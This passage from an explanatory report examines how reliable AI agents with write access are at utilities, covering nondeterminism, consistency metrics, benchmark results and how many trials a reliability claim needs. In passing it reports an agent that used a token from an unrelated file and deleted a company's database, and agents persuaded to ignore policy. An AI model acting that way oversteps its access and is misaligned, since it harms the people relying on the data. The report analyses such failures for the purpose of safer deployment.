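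A utility that rents its model may be unable to set the temperature to zero. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error when a request sets any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the decoder's random sequence, helps only partly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports occasional differences among thousands of responses from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds. Utilities that run their own servers can control the batches, but replacing the hardware may still change the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that results at temperature zero varied with the type and number of GPUs, and recommends calculating at higher numerical precision.

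Other variation comes from outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list retrieved documents, timeouts, retries and live databases among the sources. Fixing the random seed does not stop a database row from changing between two runs. To repeat a run exactly, engineers would have to freeze the model's software and replay every tool result the agent received the first time.

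Agents tend to be more consistent in the order they use tools than in the values they enter. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, with random sampling on and tools that always returned the same data. Across repeated runs, the order of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1, and the values entered had an average agreement of 0.69. The differences in values did little harm in those tasks, since looking up "alice" works as well as "Alice", but a different value in a pump command can start a different pump.

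### Why identical output is not enough

If a utility removed all of this variation, its engineers could replay a failure exactly, which would help them find the cause, and a test that passed yesterday would pass again today. They still couldn't tell what the agent would do with a message it had never processed.

Cryptographic hash functions are an extreme case of the same gap. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and the same text always gives the same string. But changing one letter changes the string completely, and nobody knows what the new string will be without running the function. A PLC program is predictable because an engineer can read its rule. If the rule starts the pump below 1.5 metres, the engineer knows the pump will start at 1.37 metres, even if nobody has tested that depth. A language model contains no comparable rule that an engineer could read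 to find out which permit status a new message will produce.

Rabanser and colleagues reworded test instructions for 15 models without changing the meaning, and the effect on success varied substantially from model to model. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. The tasks, general research questions and airline customer service, are very different from control-room work, but crews also report the same event in different words.

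Making a model more deterministic can make it less accurate. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained small models to widen the gap between their two highest-scoring tokens, regardless of whether the top token was correct. The share of mathematics answers that differed between batch sizes fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

### The argument for predictability

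The case for demanding predictability from agents with write access has four premises:

1. People and machines act on records and settings without rechecking them.
2. Engineers design protections and procedures around failures they have foreseen.
3. Some errors do harm before anyone can correct them.
4. An average success rate reveals neither which actions fail nor how badly.

Therefore, an agent with write access must have a high success rate and fail only in ways that people can foresee and that stay within known bounds.

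A system of record exists so that people do not have to check everything themselves. In the earlier example, the officer who issued two permits for a live line was following his procedure. Other agents can add to this reliance. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, other agents come to trust a purchasing agent's output implicitly over time. The scenario is an illustration, not evidence of how often this happens. Reliance also has limits, since the line crew does its own voltage test.

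The premise about foreseen failures matches how high-hazard industries work. Rabanser and colleagues cite the hazard and operability studies of chemical plants, which examine how a departure from normal operation could spread, and the risk assessments of nuclear plants, which estimate a probability for each known type of failure. Some protections work even when nobody foresaw the cause of the failure. A pressure switch stops the pump whether the fault lies in a valve, an operator or an agent. But someone had to foresee that the pressure could rise too far, and the switch cannot detect a false permit, which does not itself change the pressure.

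Even a complete correction can come too late to prevent harm. PocketOS recovered its data after about three days, but customers had already come for their cars. Operators may have much less time than that. In July 1988, maintenance workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea had removed a safety valve from a pump. Lord Cullen's *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990) concluded that the night shift started the pump without knowing this, after failures in the platform's permit system. The leaking fuel exploded within minutes, and 167 people died. No AI was involved, but an agent that loses or falsifies a permit could leave a shift equally uninformed.

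Success rates don't measure how serious errors are. Suppose two agents each make 10,000 changes to a maintenance database and get 99% of them right. The first agent's 100 errors are all misspelled street names, which take five minutes each to fix, or about eight hours in total. The second agent misspells 99 street names and marks one live line as de-energised. Aviation avoids this problem by setting separate targets for each level of severity, with a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

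Errors take less work to catch when they are predictable. If all 100 errors in this example occur in messages from one contractor, the company can send those messages to a person and let the agent handle the rest. If the errors have no pattern, someone has to check all 10,000 changes to find them. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar comparison in reply to the claim that reliability will follow from capability. They concede that a model that never failed would need no separate test of where it fails, but say that current models are far from that.

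### Human operators also make errors

Utilities already let people issue permits and switch circuit breakers, even though people make mistakes that nobody predicts. It may seem unfair to require an agent to be more predictable than the operator it assists.

Analysts have published probabilities for human error since the early days of nuclear risk assessment. The table lists values from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for nuclear power plants, and from Williams's *HEART* (1986), a method for assessing tasks in any industry.

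| Task | Probability of error | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong control among similar ones that differ only in their labels (Swain and Guttmann) | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.009 |
| The same choice on a panel laid out as a diagram of the plant (Swain and Guttmann) | 0.0005 | 0.00005 to 0.005 |
| A routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill (Williams) | 0.02 | 0.007 to 0.045 |
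| Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking (Williams) | 0.003 | 0.0008 to 0.007 |
| Changing the state of a system in one attempt, without procedures or supervision (Williams) | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.42 |

Williams multiplies these values to account for bad conditions, by up to 11 when time is short. An operator who follows procedures under severe time pressure would then make an error about once in 30 attempts (0.003 × 11 = 0.033).

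These numbers are rough. They combine field data with expert judgement, some of the ranges span a factor of ten or more, and many of the data come from control rooms with dials and switches. They are also better suited to slips and skipped steps than to bad decisions, and neither handbook gives a value for a decision such as deleting a company's database to get past a mismatched password. The values should not be compared with GPT-6.1 Terra's error rates, which come from prompts designed to cause errors.

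Still, the table links errors to kinds of task and to conditions that a manager can change, and no one has yet compiled an equivalent for agents. Designers can't predict which operator will pick the wrong switch, but they know that similar switches lead to mistakes and that a better layout reduces them. Procedures such as reading a switching instruction back to the control room exist because people have long experience of how other people fail. That experience doesn't cover an agent that closes the wrong work order because a message contains the word "finished".

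Agents also differ from operators in speed and in how widely their errors repeat. Agents running the same model at a hundred stations could all make the same mistake on the same day, while a tired operator's mistake is confined to one station. The objection does show that perfection is the wrong standard. If a utility knew an agent's failures as well as it knows its operators', and they were no worse and no more frequent, it would have little reason to reject the agent as unpredictable. Colleagues also trust operators' entries, some of which have killed people, so the premises about reliance, early harm and averages apply to operators as well as agents.

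### Whether the surrounding system is enough

Engineers often build safe systems from parts they can't predict. If a runtime gate outside the agent stops every harmful write, the agent's unpredictability hardly matters.

This objection is right wherever a simple rule can separate acceptable writes from unacceptable ones. If a gate accepts only starting levels between 1 and 4 metres for the reservoir pump, the worst an agent can do with that setting is leave the reservoir fuller or emptier than planned. The gate rechecks every value, so the premise that nobody rechecks them is false for this setting. A delay before a write takes effect can also give people time to correct an error before it does harm.

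Permit records are harder to validate. "De-energised" is an allowed status, so the gate would have to check that the line is actually off. It could read the current from the SCADA system and reject the entry if 240 amps were flowing. But a live line that supplies no load carries almost no current, so the gate would also need voltage readings and switch positions, and its designers would have to foresee that need. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may combine tools in sequences nobody anticipated, and that unpredictable behaviour makes risks hard to assess before deployment.

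The agent's behaviour also affects how much a gate has to catch. Suppose a gate misses one harmful write in a hundred. If the agent proposes ten harmful writes a year, one gets through every ten years on average. If a new version of the model proposes 1,000 a year, ten get through every year with the same gate. The gate's average success rate has the same weakness as the agent's, because the writes the gate misses may be the most dangerous.

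The requirement for foreseeable, bounded failures therefore applies to the agent and its safeguards together. The safeguards can meet much of it, but their designers need to know roughly what the agent will propose and how often.

### What predictability costs in flexibility

A company uses a language model because it can handle requests that nobody wrote a rule for. If every step had to be known beforehand, a conventional program would be cheaper and easier to test. *Stochastic CHAOS* goes further, claiming in its subtitle that "Deterministic Inference Kills". Rabanser and colleagues accept the milder point that varied output is useful in a brainstorming tool, and that an agent that can try several paths may cope better with an unexpected obstacle.

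Safety depends on which changes an agent can make at the end of a task, so predictability doesn't require it to take identical steps each time. An agent that diagnoses a pump fault can read the vibration history before or after the maintenance notes, and can word its findings differently each time. If the only change it can make is to draft a work order for a supervisor, the company can allow a great deal of variation in the earlier steps.

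Letting an agent choose its own method is more dangerous when it is also free to find other ways to write to a system. The PocketOS agent used that freedom when it took a token from an unrelated file. Limiting the freedom has a drawback, because an agent that must stop at an unfamiliar obstacle will sometimes stop when improvising would have solved the problem. If a main is leaking at night and no supervisor is available, the delay could itself do damage. Utilities accept the same trade-off with people when they require a second signature on a switching plan.

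The three objections narrow the need for predictability to the effects of write actions, but they don't remove it. A utility needs to know which records and settings an agent could get wrong, under what conditions, and how bad the result could be before someone stops it. For a reservoir level, the utility may be able to work out most of this from a fixed range, even if the agent is erratic. A success rate of 99% is not enough for a permit status, where the utility needs either an independent measurement of the line or good evidence of when the agent misreads a message.

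## Measuring consistency, robustness and calibration

A published score for an AI agent is usually an average success rate, often from a single attempt at each task. To learn when an agent fails, researchers run the same task several times, reword it, make the agent's tools fail, and ask the agent how confident it is in its result.

### Success once and success every time

Two measures with confusingly similar names summarise repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. Pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

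pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and a 34% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). As the number of attempts k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Pass@k suits work in which someone can keep one good attempt and discard the rest. For example, a programmer with automatic checks can ask for ten versions of a function and use any that passes. An agent that updates a permit database can't discard its failed attempts, because every attempt changes the record. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* that researchers commonly use pass@k even to measure consistency. They consider pass^k a better fit for mission-critical work. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring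 rule) for customer-service agents.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a utility tests two agents on ten equally common kinds of message from its crews. Agent A succeeds with probability 0.9 on every kind. Agent B always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pass@5 | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| Pass^5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
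| True outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| Expected estimate from five runs | 0.71 | 1 |

Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on one task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64 on every task. Agent B scores 1 even on the tenth kind of task, which it always fails, because (0 − 1)² is also 1. An agent that failed every task would score 1 too, so the metric is of little use without the success rate.

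Testers have to estimate p from a few runs, which on average makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. In five runs of one task, A succeeds five times with probability 59% and scores 1. It succeeds four times with probability 33% and scores 0.36, and three times with probability 7% and scores 0.04. The weighted average is about 0.71, although the true value is 0.64. The excess is 4p(1 − p)/K for K runs, so A would need 36 runs per task to reduce it to 0.01. With five runs per task, an agent with p = 0.5 on every task would average 0.20 instead of 0.

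If 20 messages arrive in a day in a random mix, both agents have the same chance of handling them all without an error, 0.9^20 or about 12%. But if the utility sends the tenth kind of message to a person, B stops making errors, while A still makes some.

A is still the better choice for work where a failed attempt is obvious and harmless, such as a search that returns nothing. A will nearly always succeed by the second or third try, while B will fail on the tenth kind however often it tries.

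### Twelve metrics and two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. They use "predictability" to mean only whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, which is narrower than people's ability to foresee failures. They use "safety" to mean how often an agent breaks rules and how severe the consequences are.

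| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action in the same proportions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail |
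| Robustness | Environment | Success when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompts | Success when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
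| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. It used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The agent passes only if the database ends in the expected state, which makes τ-bench closer than GAIA to working with a utility's system of record.

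Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where possible.

Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong reference answers, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26. Removing the faulty tasks improved the predictability and safety scores of almost every agent, because a confident, correct agent appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong. A utility that builds a test from old permit records would have the same problem wherever a clerk entered the wrong status.

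### Repeated runs

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and newer models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The true values are probably even lower, because five-run estimates are biased upward and the tests used temperature zero. Small models often matched or beat large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. They also suggest that some of the high scores on GAIA's hardest questions came from weak models failing the same tasks every time, which counts as consistent.

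Two of the metrics compare the steps an agent takes across runs. The first measures how much two runs differ in the share of each type of action. The second measures differences in order by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. Agents were more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order.

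When an agent can write to a system, the order of its actions can matter more than the mix. Suppose an agent reads the current on a line and then records the line as de-energised, and on the next run does the same in reverse. The two runs score 1 for consistency in the mix of actions and 0 for consistency in their order. In the second run, the record is already wrong before the agent reads the 240 amps.

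The study does not report whether agents that vary their steps also fail more. Yagubyan tested this in 1,140 runs of office tasks, of which 77.1% were correct. The half of the model and task combinations whose tool sequences matched more closely from run to run had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the other half. Part of that gap may come from the tasks, since a simple request leaves less room for both variation and mistakes.

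The vagueness of a request affected the values agents entered more than the choice of model did. Agreement between runs averaged 0.72 for specific requests and 0.52 for vague ones such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." A utility may therefore gain more from a form with fields for a line's number and state than from a better model.

In the same experiment, 60% of the differences between runs first appeared in the first two steps. Yagubyan recommends comparing those two steps with a reference run as a low-overhead warning sign. This check would be a poor safeguard for an agent that looks up several records before it changes one, because the write happens after the first two steps.

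### Reworded requests and changed formats

Each robustness metric is a ratio, capped at 1:

R = success rate under changed conditions / success rate under normal conditions

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when its requests are reworded scores 0.9.

To test reworded requests, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models did almost as well on the reworded τ-bench tasks, but several did much worse on GAIA. The researchers attribute this to the structure of the tasks. An airline agent has only a few valid sequences of tool calls, so it often makes the same calls even if it slightly misreads the request, while on the open web a slight misreading can start a completely different search.

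That is encouraging for an agent with five functions in a maintenance database, but less reassuring about the values it enters, because the agent can misread a message and still choose the right function while entering the wrong pump number.

Some of the rewordings also changed the difficulty. In one sample question, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out either. Rewordings like this make an agent appear more robust than it is.

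The ratio has another weakness because it compares two averages. If an agent gets eight of ten tasks right with the original wording and a different eight right with the new wording, it scores a perfect 1. Comparing results task by task would reveal the change.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports a smaller experiment with 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Changes to the requests included synonyms, reordered details, irrelevant information and corrections partway through. The two models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old. Agents using Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 (88.1%) with the heaviest changes. Agents using GPT-4o also succeeded in about 88% of runs with the heaviest changes.

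Gupta claims that single-run success rates overestimate reliability by 20 to 40%, but the paper's comparison of one run with two does not support this. The largest drop in any of the four areas is from 87.5% for one success to 75% for two in a row, and scheduling shows no drop. The experiment ran each task only twice per setting, so it cannot show what would happen over more runs.

Changes in format caused little trouble in the larger study. Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields (flight_number became flightNumber), rewrote times (14:00:00 became 2:00 PM) and wrapped replies in an extra layer, and most models scored close to 1. These changes all preserved the meaning of the data, so the results don't show how models would handle a more dangerous change, such as a control-system update that switches a level from metres to feet under the same field name.

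### Failing tools

Fault injection means making tools fail on purpose to learn how an agent responds. Rabanser and colleagues gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts, server errors, refusals for too many requests, and network failures made up 90% of the faults, and the rest were incomplete, malformed or empty replies. Most models scored near 1 in this test.

The test was milder than it appears from the 20% fault rate. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it passes the fault to the agent. The chance of recovery is 30% on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. A lasting fault therefore occurs in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021, or about 2%, of calls. Only about one call in 500 ends with incomplete, malformed or empty data. The near-perfect scores may be due as much to the test software as to the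 agents.

*ReliabilityBench* passes error messages straight to the agent. The agent failed 5 of 80 runs when the only fault was a limit on the number of requests, 1 of 80 with timeouts, 2 of 80 with partial replies and 3 of 80 with a mixture. Gupta concludes that request limits do the most damage and that mixed faults partly cancel out, but with so few failures, chance could easily produce this ranking. The comparison of agent designs uses slightly more data. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and a more complex one that also reviews its own failures recovered from 35 of 52.

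Both experiments largely omit two kinds of fault that matter to a utility. One is a plausible but outdated reading, like the depth sensor stuck at 1.25 metres. Gupta includes stale data in the mixture but gives no separate result for it.

The other is a write that takes effect even though the confirmation is lost. In both sets of published code, a call that times out never changes anything, so retrying is always safe. On a real network, the maintenance system may have accepted an order for a pump seal before the connection dropped, and an agent that retries will order a second one.

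### Stated confidence

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. To measure calibration, they grouped the tasks into bins of similar confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its actual success rate:

P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

In this formula, n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, N is the total number of tasks, y_b is the success rate in the bin, and c_b is its average confidence as a fraction.

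Discrimination measures whether confidence separates successes from failures. The researchers pair every success with every failure and count the pairs in which the success has the higher confidence:

P_AUROC = (pairs with higher confidence for the success) / (successes × failures)

A score of 1 means that every success has a higher confidence than every failure. Random confidence scores would get about 0.5.

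Agent B from the earlier example shows why both metrics are necessary. If it reports 90% confidence on every task, it is perfectly calibrated, since it succeeds 90% of the time, but its confidence doesn't show which kind of message it gets wrong. If it instead reports 95% for the nine kinds it handles correctly and 60% for the tenth, its calibration falls to about 0.90 but its discrimination is perfect. The utility could then catch every error by sending any message with confidence below 80% to a person.

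The Brier score combines both properties. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence on one task and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score rises from 0.91 for the uniform ratings to 0.96 for the more useful ones.

Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models are generally the best calibrated. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, where agents change a database, confidence was a poor guide to which changes needed checking. All the agents were badly overconfident, and the newer Claude models had improved only modestly. For most models, keeping only the high-confidence results worked no better than choosing at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 beat random choice, and they did so modestly.

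These ratings also come too late for a utility to prevent an error. The agent gives them when the task is over, after a refund has gone out or a permit status has changed. The utility would need a rating before the write, and the study did not test whether such ratings are reliable. The researchers relied on the agent's own ratings because companies that rent a model usually cannot inspect its internal scores.

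### Rule violations and rare severe failures

On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, got transaction amounts wrong, skipped identity checks or let a customer persuade them to ignore a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. An agent can pick the right function and still enter the wrong number, which for a pump would mean setting the wrong level for it to start at. The newest models broke the fewest rules, and severe violations were rare.

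Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. Harm severity looks only at the tasks with one:

S_harm = 1 − average severity of the tasks with a violation

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts. The safety score combines the two metrics as 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm).

The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other dimensions would hide rare, severe failures. The safety score can also hide these failures because it is itself an average. For example, an agent that makes four misspellings in 100 tasks, each a low-severity violation, has a safety score of 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that makes no misspellings in 100 tasks but records one live line as de-energised has the same score, 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99.

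The study's online dashboard has a real example. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page lists a safety score of 0.95 on the airline tasks for the model of that name, which is not among the final 15. The model's compliance was 0.923 and its harm score 0.400, so it broke a rule in 7.7% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6. If the dashboard used the weights in the final paper, at least a fifth of those violations must have been in the highest category, because low and medium violations alone cannot average more than 0.5.

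GPT-4o assigned the severity ratings by reading the record of each run and scoring any errors from 0 to 10. The researchers acknowledge that such a judge is itself unreliable, and they leave human validation to future work. The formula that converts the scores into weights is also lenient. The judge's instructions describe 6 to 8 as "high" and give data-integrity problems as an example, but the formula counts those scores as medium, with a weight of 0.5. A false entry in a permit database is a data-integrity problem, and it could be the most dangerous error the agent makes.

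### The overall score

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues found that it improved only a little over 24 months of model releases, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA, while success rates rose steadily.

The dashboard page for Princeton's *Agent* study gives the following scores for GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in the study. The page does not label the two benchmarks, but the lower consistency in the first column suggests that it is GAIA.

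| | Probably GAIA | Probably τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Safety (not in the overall score) | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The robustness scores raise both totals. In the first column, consistency and predictability alone average about 0.71. The perfect safety score in that column is weak evidence about the safety of write actions, because GAIA tasks mostly involve finding information.

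Two features of the overall score affect the finding of slow progress, in opposite directions. The Brier score rises with the success rate even if an agent learns nothing about its own errors. An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.76 when it succeeds on 60% of tasks and 0.91 when it succeeds on 90%. Some of the small gain in reliability may therefore reflect only a higher success rate, which makes the slow progress more striking. But most models already score near 1 on two of the three robustness tests, so that part of the total had little room to rise. The low outcome consistency is better evidence of a real problem, because neither objection applies to it.

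The study used one software setup for each benchmark, and a different one could change the results. Models released after May 2026 may do better. None of the tasks in these experiments involved a permit, a pump or a circuit breaker, so the scores are not estimates of how reliable an agent would be at a utility.

The methods transfer more easily than the scores. A utility could collect last year's crew messages, have experienced staff confirm the correct permit status for each, and run the agent repeatedly on the original and reworded versions. It should then list every false "de-energised" entry individually, whatever the average.

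## How many trials a reliability claim needs

If an agent handles 100 crew messages without a single false "de-energised" entry, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%. A test without failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and lowering that limit tenfold takes about ten times as many trials.

### A test without failures

Suppose every trial has the same probability of failure, p, and no trial affects another. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, a tester finds the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%:

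(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, p is roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

The 95% refers to the test procedure. If the agent's failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one test in twenty would finish without a failure. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the agent's failure rate is within the limit, because that probability also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

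A claim of at most one failure in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a claim of at most one in 10,000 requires about 30,000. An agent that makes 200 write actions a day would take 150 days to reach 30,000. Someone also has to check each action against the facts, because an unnoticed false entry would count as a success.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in 3,000, it has a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 58,000, which is far lower than the one in 1,000 that the test supports.

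### What one failure changes

If one trial fails, the tester has to include the probability of exactly one failure in the calculation:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

With one failure in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 4.74/n. One failure in 3,000 trials therefore raises the limit from one in 1,000 to about one in 630. To support the original claim of at most one failure in 1,000, the test would require about 4,740 trials with one failure, or 6,300 with two.

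The tester should choose the number of trials in advance. If she plans 3,000 trials but extends the test to 4,740 after a failure, a bad agent gets a second chance to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Engineers also tend to fix whatever caused the failure, so later trials test a different agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the software. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without failure. If an engineer edits the prompt so that the agent handles the word "finished" correctly, the cautious choice is to restart the trial count at zero.

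### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range for how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The standard gives these ranges on two scales, and confusing them can make a system look far safer than it is.

The standard uses one scale for functions that have to act no more than once a year. The pressure switch at the pumping station acts only when the pressure gets too high, so it is rated by the average probability that it fails when needed. The other scale is for functions that act more often or continuously, such as an interlock that keeps a pump off whenever its inlet valve is closed, and it limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

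The table adds the amount of failure-free testing that would show, with 95% confidence, that a function is within the upper limit for each level.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 years |
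| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,200 years |

Any failure probability below 0.0001 meets the numerical requirement for SIL 4. Rabanser and colleagues give the requirement as below 0.00001, but that figure is the bottom of the SIL 4 range.

Test results alone aren't enough for a system to meet a safety integrity level (SIL) under IEC 61508, because the standard also has requirements for how engineers design and check the system. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4. The standard also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

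An agent that updates permits does not perform a safety function in the standard's sense, so it has no SIL, but the scales are still a useful comparison. An agent that writes all day belongs on the second scale, although 30,000 clean writes would look like enough for SIL 4 on the first. At 200 writes a day, one dangerous write in 10,000 is 0.00083 dangerous failures per hour, or 83 times the upper limit for SIL 1. Showing that the agent is within that limit would take 2.5 million clean writes, or 34 years of operation.

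### The size of agent benchmarks

Published tests of agents use far fewer trials than this. The table gives the limits that a perfect score would support in the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues (τ-bench and GAIA) and by Yagubyan (office tasks).

| Test | Runs per model | Limit if all runs are independent | Distinct tasks | Limit if each task counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | 130 | 2.3% | 26 | 10.9% |
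| GAIA | 825 | 0.36% | 165 | 1.8% |
| Office tasks | 190 | 1.6% | 19 | 14.6% |

The last column applies to an agent that always succeeds or always fails on a given task. Repeating a task adds no information about such an agent, so 130 runs of 26 tasks count as only 26 trials, just short of the 29 clean demands needed for SIL 1. For a real agent, the 130 runs count as somewhere between 26 and 130 trials, depending on how much its results vary between runs of the same task.

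These benchmarks are big enough to show that an agent is unreliable. GPT-5.5 failed at least a fifth of its tasks on both of the benchmarks Rabanser and colleagues used, and fewer than 3,000 trials would be enough to detect that. But as agents improve, benchmarks of this size will no longer distinguish an agent that fails once in 100 tasks from one that fails once in 10,000.

### The case against relying on tests alone

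Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

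They also examine two possible shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment with one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain. In their data from a command and control system, the mean time to the next failure increased less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

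The other shortcut is to have several programs vote. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested the independence assumption with 27 separately written versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A utility that asks three agents to vote on a permit status should expect the same problem, especially if they run on the same model, because all three could misread the same ambiguous message.

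Littlewood and Strigini reach their conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure has the following probability of running for a further time t:

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. An agent that has run for 150 days without an error therefore has an even chance of running another 150 days without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer would first need to see a billion failure-free hours.

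These arguments concern extremely low failure rates, and testing can support more modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one as low as aircraft systems require.

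Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing the one-in-a-billion claim takes 1.3 years. Agents fit this exception better than flight controls do. If an agent needs 30 seconds to process a message and the utility runs 100 copies at once, the utility could complete 2.5 million trials in nine days.

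Someone has to decide whether each output is correct, a difficulty Butler and Finelli also warn about. At one minute per message, checking 2.5 million results by hand would take one person more than 20 years. A utility that gets 200 messages a day collects only 73,000 a year, so nearly all of the test messages would have to be artificial.

### Ordinary messages and storms

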